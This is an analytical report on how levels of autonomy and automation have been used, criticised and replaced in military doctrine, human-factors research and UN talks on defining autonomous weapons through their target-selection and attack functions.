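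Another revision may follow. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued on 5 June 2026, President Trump told the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary) to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year. No new version had appeared in news coverage by mid-August, and it isn't clear whether the department met the deadline or intends to change the categories.

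Military planners still use the loop categories to describe progress. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports on targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026, separately from the directive. The doctrine describes current systems as "human in the loop" and predicts a move to systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. It also says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Although the Board advised against levels in 2012, the doctrine presents autonomy as a sequence of unnumbered steps, much as the old roadmaps did.

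## Which researchers gave up levels, which revised them and which defend them

Much of the argument about levels took place outside the Pentagon, among researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. They usually write about levels of automation and take most of their examples from cockpits, control rooms and cars. Few of them went from supporting levels to rejecting them. The best-known researchers who proposed scales mostly revised them, and the clearest case of adopting levels and then dropping them comes from airlines.

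### Sheridan, Clough and NIST

Sheridan revised his approach without abandoning levels. The model he published with Parasuraman and Wickens in 2000 replaced a single level for the whole system with a separate level for each of four stages of work. In *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition* (2018), he criticised one level of a widely used scale for cars published by SAE, an engineers' society. At that level, called "conditional" automation, the car drives itself but a person must take over when prompted. Sheridan analysed ways to improve the definition, which suggests he still saw some use in levels.

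Clough turned his list for unmanned aircraft into a matrix but kept the eleven levels. Baker and Phillips (2025), in *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy*, point out that he also moved the line between single aircraft and groups, from between levels 4 and 5 in his first version to between levels 5 and 6 in his last. "Level 5" could therefore describe a group of aircraft or a single one, depending on the version.

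Baker and Phillips also think the scale implies that each aircraft must reach about level 4 or 5 by itself before it can join a group, which they find too restrictive. A drone that only holds its position and relays radio messages could be vital to a group even if it could not adapt to faults.

NIST's researchers changed their minds further. They came to doubt the overall index they had once planned, but they too kept levels for a machine's independence from humans.

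### The "Seven Deadly Myths"

The sharpest criticism came from people who had not written any of these scales. In their 2013 paper *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues attacked the idea that levels give a scientific basis for planning new machines. They quote the Defense Science Board at length and say its task force unanimously found the definitions of levels irrelevant to the real problems.

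The two documents are not independent, because David Woods, one of the article's four authors, was a member of the task force. Two others, Johnson and Bradshaw, had already criticised levels in 2011, so the article did not mark a change of mind for them. The article is best read as a fuller statement of the Board's case by people who already agreed with it.

It adds seven reasons of its own. Some resemble earlier objections, for example that the order of the levels is not always clear and that autonomy depends on the task and its context. A more distinctive complaint is that levels treat very different kinds of work as interchangeable, which encourages designers to think that a machine can take over one activity without changing the rest of the work.

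Suppose software takes over spotting vehicles in a drone's video. The analyst who used to do it no longer watches the footage, and so no longer knows which trucks pass every morning. When the software reports a suspicious truck, nobody in the unit knows that it delivers bread. A level would show that the computer now does the spotting, but not that the unit has lost this knowledge.

Bradshaw and colleagues also say that levels describe how to divide duties, whereas many of the hard problems concern teamwork. Their example is a colleague who does every task well alone but can't coordinate with anyone. They add that levels are not centred on the human and give designers little help in turning a study of people's work into software. A supporter who uses levels as a label could reasonably answer that a short scale was never meant to do these things, but that answer doesn't help a programme that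 has used levels as its plan. Bradshaw and colleagues argue from examples and earlier research, and report no experiment of their own comparing teams that designed with levels and without them.

The paper replaces the single scale with a graph whose axes are the two senses of autonomy that Johnson and Bradshaw distinguished in 2011, self-sufficiency and self-directedness. Giving a lot of freedom to a machine with little ability is over-trust, and giving little freedom to a very capable one is under-reliance. Even a machine with plenty of both can cause trouble if the people working with it don't understand what it is doing.

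The graph is useful for weapons because it separates two ways of making an attack safer. Engineers can improve a loitering munition's ability to tell a military radar from a civilian one, or commanders can require a person to approve each attack. The first change increases the munition's self-sufficiency, and the second reduces its self-directedness. Both axes still run from low to high, so the authors have not given up grading machines and mainly object to doing it on a single line.

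### Kaber's doubts and the replies

The debate became more direct in 2018, when the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to models of how people and automation interact. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the issue opened with an article by David Kaber, then at North Carolina State University. Kaber and Mica Endsley had published their own ten-level taxonomy in 1999.

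In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, one of the replies to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning report that he worried that experiments on levels gave inconsistent results and that the models might not describe what operators of complex systems do. He accepted that levels would be little use to designers if nobody could connect them to observed performance. But he wanted to repair them by describing each level in more detail, including its likely effects on people. He found levels convenient and was reluctant to discard them without a replacement.

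Kaber had not changed his mind a year later. In a 2019 talk, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, he recommended that designers start with the 1999 levels when working out the concept of a new system, then add other methods, several of them from the replies to his article. They would use his more detailed levels during detailed design. By the time engineers were testing prototypes, they would rely mainly on methods that study how people and machines work together. This makes Kaber a reviser who gave levels a smaller role near the start of a project.

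Most of the replies took a similar view. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, which appeared online before the issue, defended the model he had developed with Parasuraman and Sheridan. He thought simplifying some parts and elaborating others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. Burns, in *Automation and the Human Factors Race to Catch Up* (2018), agreed with Kaber and asked for richer models, more complex laboratory studies and observation of people at work.

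According to Kaber's summary of her reply, Endsley thought levels were useful but too narrow, and she proposed a larger model in which the level is one of several factors. Her slides for *Situation awareness and the future of automation* show the level as a choice that designers make for each function, from fully manual to fully automatic. They also describe what she calls the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and be able to take over.

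Kaber's summary also includes two less friendly replies. Neelam Naikar objected that levels describe who does each job, when it would be more useful to know who could do it. On a warship, for example, an officer and a computer may both be able to assign a missile to a target. A level shows which of them is doing so now, but after a power failure the captain needs to know whether the other can take over.

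Mary Cummings thought levels could classify systems but had no further use in design. Of the researchers in the exchange, she comes closest to being a former supporter, because she co-wrote a 2007 experimental study that later reviewers used as evidence about degrees of automation. But a researcher can test levels without believing in them, so the study alone doesn't show that she changed her mind.

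Kaber himself rejected levels of autonomy in a second paper published in 2018, which Schraagen discusses in *Bounded Autonomy*, a chapter of a book on military AI. Kaber distinguishes automation from autonomy and says that only automation has levels. By his definition, an autonomous machine must be able to keep working in its environment, perform without help, and govern itself by setting goals and strategies. A machine that lacks any of these is merely automated, so Kaber calls "semi-autonomous" a misnomer.

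Schraagen applies this test to close-in weapons such as Phalanx. They are built to survive at sea and can work without human help in the conditions their designers planned for, but they do not set their own goals. They meet only two of the three conditions, so under this test they are not autonomous at all. Kaber holds that no machine today is autonomous outside known and static surroundings.

This avoids arguments about whether a gun is at level 5 or 6, but people can still argue about the three conditions. Each is a matter of degree, so someone has to decide, for example, how much self-government is enough. The definition would also be a poor basis for regulation. Schraagen points out that many weapons classed as "highly automated" would be just as lethal as autonomous ones. He adds that commanders would probably refuse a weapon that did meet the definition, because they couldn't predict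 what it would do.

Schraagen's own solution is to call the autonomy of all current weapons "bounded", meaning that people set the mission and its limits and the machine acts within them. A loitering munition has looser limits than a guided missile because it can attack any of a range of targets, but he sees this as a difference of degree. He offers no scale for measuring it. That may be wise, but two people could then accept his whole account and still disagree about whether a particular weapon's limits are tight enough.

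### Whether levels predict how operators perform

Jamieson and Skraaning wanted to go further than the other critics and consider discarding levels. Their main argument was about the evidence for a trade-off called the lumberjack effect. Supporters of the model that Wickens defends expect that, as automation increases, people will perform better and have less to do while it works, but will know less about what is going on and do worse when it fails. The name comes from the idea that a taller tree falls harder.

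In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found support for this trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that only four of the 18 used participants who were not students. They presented the results of those four alongside their own, then unpublished, experiment with licensed operators in a nuclear power plant simulator. The table gives the correlation between the amount of automation and each result. A value of 1 means the result rose consistently as automation increased, −1 that it fell consistently, and 0 that it showed no trend.

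| Participants | Routine performance on main task | Workload | Awareness of the situation | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel working outside their specialism | −0.816 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 on three measures |
| Airline pilots | 1 | – | – | – |
| Nuclear plant operators | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

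Twelve of the 15 results are 0. Of the other three, only the pilots' result fits the prediction. With more automation, the first group did worse during routine work and the nuclear operators understood the situation better, both the opposite of what was predicted.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a level to predict how a trained crew will behave, but the zeros are weaker evidence than they look. The method ranks two levels differently only if the difference between them is statistically significant. Suppose a dozen pilots average ten, eight and six errors at three levels of automation. With so few pilots, the differences might not be significant, and the study would count as 0, just as if the three averages had been identical. Experiments with professionals tend to be small because professionals are hard to recruit, so the method will often score these experiments as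 0.

The other values are also crude. If an experiment compares only two levels, its correlation can only be −1, 0 or 1, so a 1 need not mean a large effect. Jamieson and Skraaning also have doubts about the ranking method, although they used it for their own experiment to make the results comparable.

That experiment compared four levels of automation in following plant procedures. The level had a large effect on how well operators understood the situation, accounting for roughly 30% of the variation that other factors in the analysis left unexplained. The effect was in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts. This result counts against the theory, but it can't show that levels don't matter.

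Jamieson and Skraaning published further evidence from realistic simulators in 2020. Wickens and colleagues replied that the work had too little statistical power, measured some things badly and gave too little weight to what expert operators said about their own experience. The two sides were still arguing in 2024. The trade-off seems reasonably well supported for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, as Jamieson and Skraaning accept. Its effect on experienced crews doing complicated work, who include most weapon crews, is uncertain.

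They also doubt that Kaber's more detailed levels would help. To predict performance at each level, researchers need data from people working at that level on a similar system. They quote Harold Price, who wrote in a 1985 review that such data did not exist and probably never would, and they think he has been right so far. Finer levels would require even more data. Even the NASA table allows thousands of profiles, far more than anyone could test with trained crews.

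They respond to Kaber's point that nobody has a replacement by saying that a lack of alternatives doesn't make a bad prediction better. That is right if a designer relies on the prediction to decide whether a system is safe. It is less convincing when levels only help a team list its options at the start of a project, because a list can be useful without predicting anything.

### Users who dropped levels

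Jamieson and Skraaning give two examples of practitioners who tried levels and found them inadequate. The better example comes from a 2013 report by a working group for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Several airlines had written policies that defined levels of cockpit automation as a simple hierarchy. After using these definitions in training and on flights, some of the airlines concluded that the policy "assumed a linear hierarchy that does not exist".

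The airlines gave up levels because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently. A pilot may steer by hand while the computer controls the engines, or control the engines by hand while the computer steers. Neither arrangement is a higher level than the other. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. The central objection to levels is that such combinations can't be ranked. The airlines reached it through experience with ordinary crews, and they had no obvious stake in the academic argument.

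The second example is from oil drilling. At a Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop in September 2014, Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, said a technical group had considered Sheridan's levels and those of Endsley and Kaber over five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone at the workshop found the idea useful, and nobody said yes. He told Jamieson that the group thought levels too abstract to be "fit for purpose" in designing automated drilling. This is weaker evidence, because people at a workshop may keep quiet for many reasons. The group also had only been considering levels, so this is not a case of supporters giving them up.

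Critics chose both examples, and Kaber could cite the car industry's adoption of the SAE scale in response. But the SAE scale is simple partly because it leaves things out. The 2016 version that Jamieson and Skraaning discuss excludes automatic emergency braking, which takes control from the driver at the moments that matter most for safety. A similar scale for weapons might leave out a system that fires only when a missile is seconds from impact.

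### The case for comparing machines

Critics have not really answered one argument for levels, which is that people who buy, test or fight with machines have to compare them, and lists of who does what are hard to compare. Even the NATO book in which Williams and Scharre criticise levels has a chapter by Erik Theunissen and Brandon Suarez called "Choosing the Level of Autonomy". According to the book's preface, they show that a high level is often undesirable and that the best solutions combine human and machine control. They treat the level as something to choose for a task.

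Panos Antsaklis, a control engineer, makes the most direct case for using levels to compare systems. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* reports that in 2020 he called levels vital for this. He proposed calculating a level by multiplying two numbers, one for the goals a machine can achieve and one for the uncertainty it can cope with. Multiplying has an advantage over averaging, because a machine that can't handle any uncertainty scores 0 however ambitious its goals are. But a machine that scores 2 for goals and 6 for uncertainty has the same level, 12, as one that scores 6 and 2. A buyer who needs a drone for unpredictable weather would still have to look at the two numbers separately.

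Neither number measures whether a person can stop the machine, although Antsaklis also derived versions of the formula that take outside intervention into account. A 2021 proposal by Meakin accounts for intervention more simply, using the share of changes in a machine's surroundings that it handles without its supervisor. If a drone encounters 100 changes and its supervisor steps in for five of them, the share is 95%. This would be a good measure of the supervisor's workload but a bad measure of control over an attack, because it counts a small correction to the drone's course and a decision to fire as one intervention each.

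Both methods need information from the machine's designers or testers. In *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024), Jason Pittman tries to measure autonomy without it. He points out that a machine may behave more or less autonomously in use than its designers intended, and that armed forces may meet an enemy's machine without knowing anything about its design. Armed forces need a way to assess such machines, and none of the critics' alternatives provides one.

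His method records what a machine does as a series of actions, such as turning left or climbing. It compares them with a table of what a human would do, measures how far the two series differ, and converts the result into a level from 1 to 5. He presents the method as a concept and does not test it on a machine.

As it stands, the method seems to measure how differently from a human the machine behaves. Suppose a human pilot would climb, turn left and descend. A drone that does the same differs by 0 and gets level 1, even if no human is controlling it. A drone that turns left before climbing has two actions out of place. If each counts as one difference, it gets level 2. If it flies this manoeuvre three times, the difference is 6, beyond the top of the scale. Pittman describes the level as normalised but gives no rule for adjusting it to the length of the observation. An enemy could also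 make an autonomous drone look remotely piloted by programming it to fly as a person would.

### Scales still in use

Industry has kept writing scales despite these objections. Baker and Phillips list scales for surgical robots, factories, telephone networks and drones, usually running from 0 to 5 like the one for cars. The drone scales they cite concern flight and come from trade and technology websites, dated 2019 to 2021.

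In war, a claim about a drone's autonomy in attack may matter more than one about its autonomy in flight. Schraagen cites a 2023 report in *New Scientist* that Ukraine was using a drone in "autonomous attack mode" to find and strike military objects. That phrase names a function and a setting, so it describes the drone as a weapon better than a flight level would, but it doesn't specify whether an operator could call off the strike.

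Baker and Phillips's own scale for spacecraft is a recent example with a military sponsor. Baker works for a defence company, and Phillips works for the Air Force Research Laboratory, where Clough wrote his scale more than 20 years earlier. At level 0, ground controllers command everything, except that the spacecraft can enter a safe mode by itself when something goes wrong. At level 5, the spacecraft sets and carries out its own missions, and people check on it occasionally.

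Level 3, in the middle of the scale, has the old problem of combining two functions with different amounts of human control. The spacecraft can deal with faults and risks without asking anyone, but it must get approval for its mission plans. A satellite that planned its own missions but needed approval to repair a fault would not fit any level. That design might be sensible if the satellite were expensive and a bad repair could destroy it.

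Baker and Phillips avoid another part of the problem by writing separate scales for spacecraft, ground stations and the commanders who use both. This is a version of the critics' advice, since a satellite can have one level and its ground station another. At level 3 of the commanders' scale, software drafts battle plans for a person to approve, and at level 5 it develops and carries out campaign plans while the person monitors it. Even at level 5, they don't believe machines will ever replace people completely.

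They expect the levels to be useful in "public relations and marketing materials" and for explaining spacecraft to officials, lawmakers and the public, but of little help to designers. They admit that the descriptions contain undefined terms that people can interpret flexibly. This matters more for informing lawmakers than for marketing, because a company could claim level 3 or level 4 for the same satellite and the scale would not show which claim was right.

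## How treaty talks moved from loop categories to critical functions and human control

Unlike engineers or airlines, diplomats and campaigners needed a definition that showed which weapons a treaty would ban or restrict. They needed a line between two groups of weapons and had little use for a ranking of all of them. Some campaigners first drew that line with the loop categories. Treaty talks later settled mostly on two functions, selecting a target and attacking it. Questions of degree remained, but they were increasingly about how much control a person must keep.

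### Human Rights Watch and the loop

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity* in November 2012, the same month the Pentagon issued its directive. The report called for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons" and explained the term by applying the loop categories to selecting targets and delivering force.

The proposed ban covered weapons with a human out of the loop and some with a human on the loop, where supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of it. Applying the ban would therefore require deciding how much supervision is too little, which the categories don't define.

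In 2013 Article 36, a British campaign group, began to argue for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, and Human Rights Watch adopted the idea. Its 2016 memorandum *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* argued that such control protects human dignity, helps armies comply with the law and leaves someone to hold responsible when an attack goes wrong. These arguments support demanding human control but give no reason to think the loop categories were mistaken.

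Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) does not use the loop labels. It describes autonomous weapons as systems that "select and engage targets without human intervention", and calls the need for meaningful human control urgent. However, the 2012 categories already included selecting and engaging targets. Human Rights Watch therefore seems to have kept its original test and added a demand about the quality of control, rather than given up on levels.

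### The Red Cross definition

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, was more explicit about levels. Its *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016), a paper for a meeting of experts in Geneva, recommends studying the human's role in targeting "rather than a purely technical focus on the 'level of autonomy'". The reason is mainly legal. The laws of war require people to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid attacks that would do excessive civilian harm, and take precautions. People can't transfer those duties to a machine, so the law already requires some human control over attacks. The ICRC thought that working out how much control the law requires would help show which kinds of autonomy were acceptable.

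The paper defines an autonomous weapon system as one with autonomy in its "critical functions", meaning that it can select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. Attacking means using force against the target, or neutralising, damaging or destroying it.

The ICRC's later paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains what "without human intervention" means. After a person activates the weapon, it uses force when its sensors detect something that matches a "target profile", a general description such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. That person therefore doesn't choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

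People have disagreed about whether the Harpy is autonomous, but under this definition it is, because the weapon selects the individual radar. Choosing hostile radars as the type of target only sets a target profile. Locking on to a target that someone has already defined does not by itself make a missile autonomous.

The definition deals with the mixed-functions objection by leaving most functions out, so a weapon can fly and navigate entirely by itself without becoming an autonomous weapon. The ICRC draws the line there because its legal concern is whether a person can judge an attack lawful, which becomes harder when that person doesn't know what the weapon will strike. The reissued *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* says commanders must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period in which it is active, a burden that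 automatic steering doesn't create by itself.

The definition doesn't depend on sophistication either. A weapon can meet it without any artificial intelligence, and the 2025 paper counts mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. It also counts sensor-fused munitions, some loitering munitions, and the close-in guns and vehicle defences that shoot down incoming projectiles, or at least says that these weapons have modes that meet the definition. Modes matter because a system like Patriot fits the definition in only one of its two.

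The ICRC deliberately included existing weapons in its definition. In 2016 it wanted states to examine what made some of them acceptable, which a definition limited to future weapons would have ruled out. It found that the defensive ones were limited to a single task, mostly against objects and vehicles, in a restricted area and for a restricted time, and that someone could switch them off. The ICRC also rejected the idea that a definition should separate "highly automated" weapons from "autonomous" ones, because many experts saw no clear technical difference and the legal questions were the same.

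The United States also opposes levels, although it disagrees with the ICRC about the need for new law. In a submission under General Assembly resolution 78/241, it said it would not be useful to define these weapons by levels of autonomy or by technical criteria, which new technology might make obsolete. It prefers to define them by whether people rely on the machine to select and engage targets, as the Pentagon's directive does. Agreement between two parties with such different aims is fairly good evidence that levels don't help define these weapons in treaty talks, but weak evidence about whether levels help engineers.

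### Grading control over an attack

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who campaigned against autonomous weapons, kept a scale but used it to grade human control over an attack. In *Staying in the Loop* (2016), he adapted Sheridan's levels and numbered them from the most human control to the least. The table's comparison with Sheridan's levels is approximate.

| Sharkey's level | What the person does | Nearest levels on Sheridan's list | Sharkey's view |
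|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | 1 | Ideal |
| 2 | Chooses from a list of targets that a program provides | 2–3 | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | Approves a target that a program has selected | 4–5 | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Has a limited time to veto the program's attack | 6 | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Takes no part | 7–10 | Unacceptable |

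The loop categories group levels 1 to 3 because a human must approve each attack in all of them. Sharkey separates level 3 because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. The Ministry of Defence says the Patriot crew themselves launched the missile that destroyed the Tornado. If so, they were operating at level 3, and the loss supports Sharkey's concern.

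His scale avoids the central objection to levels because it doesn't grade flying, navigating or anything else outside the attack. It also allows for changes of mode, since each attack can have its own level. But control over a single attack has several parts, and an operator can have more of one and less of another. For example, one operator might have eight seconds to choose a target from five symbols on a screen. Another might be shown only one target, suggested by the computer, but watch live video of it for ten minutes before approving or refusing the attack. The first operator is at level 2 and the second at level 3, yet the second arguably has more control.

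To rank the two, someone has to decide how much a choice of targets matters compared with time and information, so the weighting problem recurs within a single function.

Sharkey could answer that the first operator doesn't qualify for an acceptable level 2, because eight seconds isn't enough time to deliberate. This is a good answer because, if a person must have a choice, enough information and enough time, lacking any one of them is a failure, so nobody has to weigh one against another. But it makes his scale more like a list of minimum conditions than a ranking. It also leaves the second operator at a level he rejects, even though ten minutes of video might be a reasonable defence against automation bias.

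Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, who work on the law and philosophy of these weapons, doubt that one formula for human control can fit every weapon and use. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), they argue that the human should be able to prevent a malfunction from turning into an unlawful attack, be someone who can be held responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about life and death. How much control this requires depends on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works.

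They therefore propose rules that set the required level of human control according to the circumstances of an attack, using a version of Sharkey's scale. A person would normally have to choose the target. States could agree on exceptions, such as giving a supervisor only a veto over a purely defensive system against incoming missiles. Under such a rule, Phalanx could fire automatically at a missile over open sea but would need much closer control against a small boat near a harbour.

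This proposal keeps levels, but as requirements for particular uses of a weapon rather than as properties of the weapon itself. Whoever writes the rules must then decide how much control each use requires, which is difficult. If they distinguish three kinds of target, three kinds of surroundings, and fixed from learning software, they have 18 situations to consider. Most people would agree that, in the same city and against the same targets, a weapon with learning software needs at least as much control as one with fixed software. It's harder to say whether a weapon with learning software at sea needs more control than one with fixed software in a city.

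States would have to negotiate such cases, which amounts to choosing weights, but they would do so openly and for a stated purpose. If they failed to agree on a situation, the default would require a person to choose the target. A conventional scale has no comparable default for unforeseen cases.

### The UN expert group's definition

The main treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that 128 countries have ratified it. These countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

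The group's vocabulary came to resemble the ICRC's. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists a background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control and the critical functions" of these weapons. As in Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules, "context-appropriate" means that the control required depends on how the weapon is used.

The definition changed several times. In December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) reports that a later draft specified "without intervention by a human operating the system". Under that wording, a weapon can't be kept outside the definition by arguing that the engineers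 who programmed it intervene in its attacks, because they don't operate it.

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that the chair restored the disputed word "identify" to the definition. The added verb can make the definition narrower. If a person identifies the vehicles in a field as tanks, and a weapon then chooses one and fires, the weapon has selected and engaged a target. But a government could argue that the weapon falls outside the definition because it did not identify the target.

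Delegations also disagreed about the word "lethal". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* says many states, including Brazil, Norway and Switzerland, thought it unnecessary, arguing that lethality is an effect of using a weapon rather than one of its characteristics, and that autonomous weapons can also injure people and destroy objects. The argument continued into the last session, which opened on 31 August 2026. The UNODA (2026) list of documents, from the UN's disarmament office, includes the chair's suggestions about the definition from that day. Late in the discussions, according to a United Nations transcript, Israel welcomed the addition of "with lethal force" and thought that describing components as ones that "operate together" was less ambiguous than calling them "functionally integrated".

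On the last day, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded how the group understood the definition in paragraph 25 of its report. According to a United Nations transcript, he called it a "working characterization" based on what a system can do, not the purpose it was designed for or its primary function. The group had considered proposals to use those criteria but had not adopted them.

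He also explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. A system still falls within the definition if people give it only a category and it selects which objects in that category to attack. The Harpy seems to be covered, since "hostile radars" is a category.

The CBU-105 is harder to classify because a person chooses the group of vehicles, but the small munitions select targets within it. The ICRC lists such sensor-fused munitions as autonomous weapons. But the vehicles seem to be a specific group in the chair's sense, so the UN definition may exclude this use.

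The emphasis on capability also differs from American practice. The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020) gives the example of a missile that can recognise and attack tanks. The US military calls it semi-autonomous if an operator fires it at a tank he or she has identified, but the same missile could count as autonomous if the operator fires it to loiter over an area and find a tank. On the chair's account, the missile has the relevant capability in both cases, even though a person has determined the target in the first. He said only that the parts of the paragraph should be read together. His explanation is on record and will help people interpret the text, but it doesn't remove this tension.

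The group formally adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In the transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch says that the group's report invites the conference to "consider and endorse" the elements without prejudice to later discussions. The definition is therefore an agreed description in an expert report, not treaty law. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the paragraph was descriptive, created no new obligations and left later understandings open.

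The report also affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, but governments read this very differently. Türkiye said the phrase set no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct control. Russia wanted each state to decide the forms and methods of control. Austria wanted binding rules and complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Everyone may have been able to accept the phrase partly because it obscures much of the disagreement that an explicit scale of control would have exposed.

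Some of the detail was removed before adoption. Before the final session, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft definition "workable and principled" and urged states to keep requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version does not mention those qualities, and blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening the text. According to In den Bosch, the text still requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of a weapon in different circumstances. This preserves part of the earlier requirements but gives testers less to measure.

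The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that states gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding one immediately, as 163 of them had urged in a UN committee the month before. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed such negotiations without success. The definition could change again during those two years.

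### Whether "select" and "engage" are clear enough

Nurbanu Hayir, a legal scholar, objects in *Defining Weapon Systems with Autonomy* (2022) that "select" and "engage" are vague. This is a serious objection because these words are now used to define autonomous weapons, as levels once were. For example, the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) calls the capacity to select a target without human intervention the "definitional core" of an autonomous weapon.

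The ICRC has clarified that "engage" means applying force, so a radar that merely follows an aircraft hasn't engaged it. The idea of a target profile also shows why choosing a type of target is different from choosing a particular target. But the 2016 definition groups searching, detecting, identifying and tracking under "select", and leaves unclear what follows if a person does two of these and the machine does the others. The exception for locking on to a defined target settles one such case.

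The chair's distinction between a group and a category helps with others, although the boundary between the two is unclear. An officer watching a video might mark the twelve lorries in a convoy as targets. Another officer, knowing the convoy is coming, might tell a weapon to attack any lorry on the same road between two and three o'clock. The first has picked a specific group and the second a category, yet both weapons may destroy the same twelve lorries. But if a farmer's lorry arrived at half past two, it would be a target for the second officer's weapon and should be safe from the first's.

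It would be safe only if the first weapon could still tell the twelve lorries from others. If an hour passes and the farmer joins the convoy, a weapon that recognises only the general shape of a lorry is effectively attacking a category. A treaty could reduce this problem by limiting the time between a person identifying the target and the strike, though it probably couldn't remove every doubtful case. But levels of autonomy have doubtful cases too, and a definition with two disputed verbs gives people less to argue about than a scale with ten steps that each need interpretation.

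### Too broad or too narrow

Lundgren and Wood think that the usual kind of definition covers too much, and their own wording excludes people and animals. If read very literally, a definition covering any weapon that selects and attacks targets without further intervention could include a guard dog released into a compound. The ICRC's explanation excludes the dog reasonably well, because it refers to a weapon system whose sensors trigger force when something matches a profile, but the ICRC deliberately includes mines.

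The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest by target, place, duration and supervision. A ship's gun that fires only at missiles could remain legal. Putting a mine and a swarm of learning drones in one category would be a bad idea if everything in it had to be banned, but the ICRC's rules would treat weapons within the category differently. A state that fears losing its missile defences therefore has less reason to object to the definition than to particular rules that might follow from it.

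This broad definition makes public argument less clear. A news report that a country has used an autonomous weapon might refer to a decades-old mine or to a drone that hunts soldiers, and readers would need more detail to know which.

Some also worry that the definition covers too little. Conn (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, argues that a focus on lethal autonomous weapons may cause people to overlook other risky systems, such as software that recommends targets. Because a human remains in charge, the weapon may not count as autonomous, but using the software could still greatly increase civilian deaths. The ICRC's 2025 paper leaves such software outside its scope.

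This gap is awkward for a treaty built on human control, because a definition based on whether a human intervened can exempt the cases in which the intervention was weakest. If software proposes 90 targets and an officer approves each one after 20 seconds, the weapons may fall outside the definition because a human approved every attack. The treaty's requirements for control then wouldn't apply to them, although they would apply to a supervised gun that fires only at incoming missiles. The ordinary laws of war would still bind the officer, and states could write separate rules for targeting software.

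### What a yes-or-no test hides

A defender of levels could point out that the ICRC's definition treats very different weapons alike. A gun that protects one ship for a few minutes and a munition that searches a province for hours both count as autonomous weapons. In 2016 the ICRC itself described weapons with more freedom in time and space as having "greater autonomy", although its definition doesn't distinguish degrees of autonomy.

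The ICRC proposes limiting the things that vary, such as the area, the duration and the types of target. These limits have an advantage over levels of autonomy because some of them can be measured in ordinary units. If one weapon covers 1 square kilometre for 10 minutes and another covers 100 square kilometres for 6 hours, the second covers 100 times the area for 36 times as long, which gives it 3,600 times as much opportunity to encounter something it shouldn't attack.

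Multiplying the two numbers also gives a useful result, unlike multiplying or averaging grades. Suppose civilian vehicles resembling the target appear at a rate of one per 100 square kilometres per hour. The first weapon would encounter one about every 600 uses, and the second would encounter six in a single use. Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, as the ICRC prefers, would lower that rate because few civilian objects look like them. A bus carrying soldiers is a worse target for an autonomous weapon because it may be carrying civilians again by the time of the strike.

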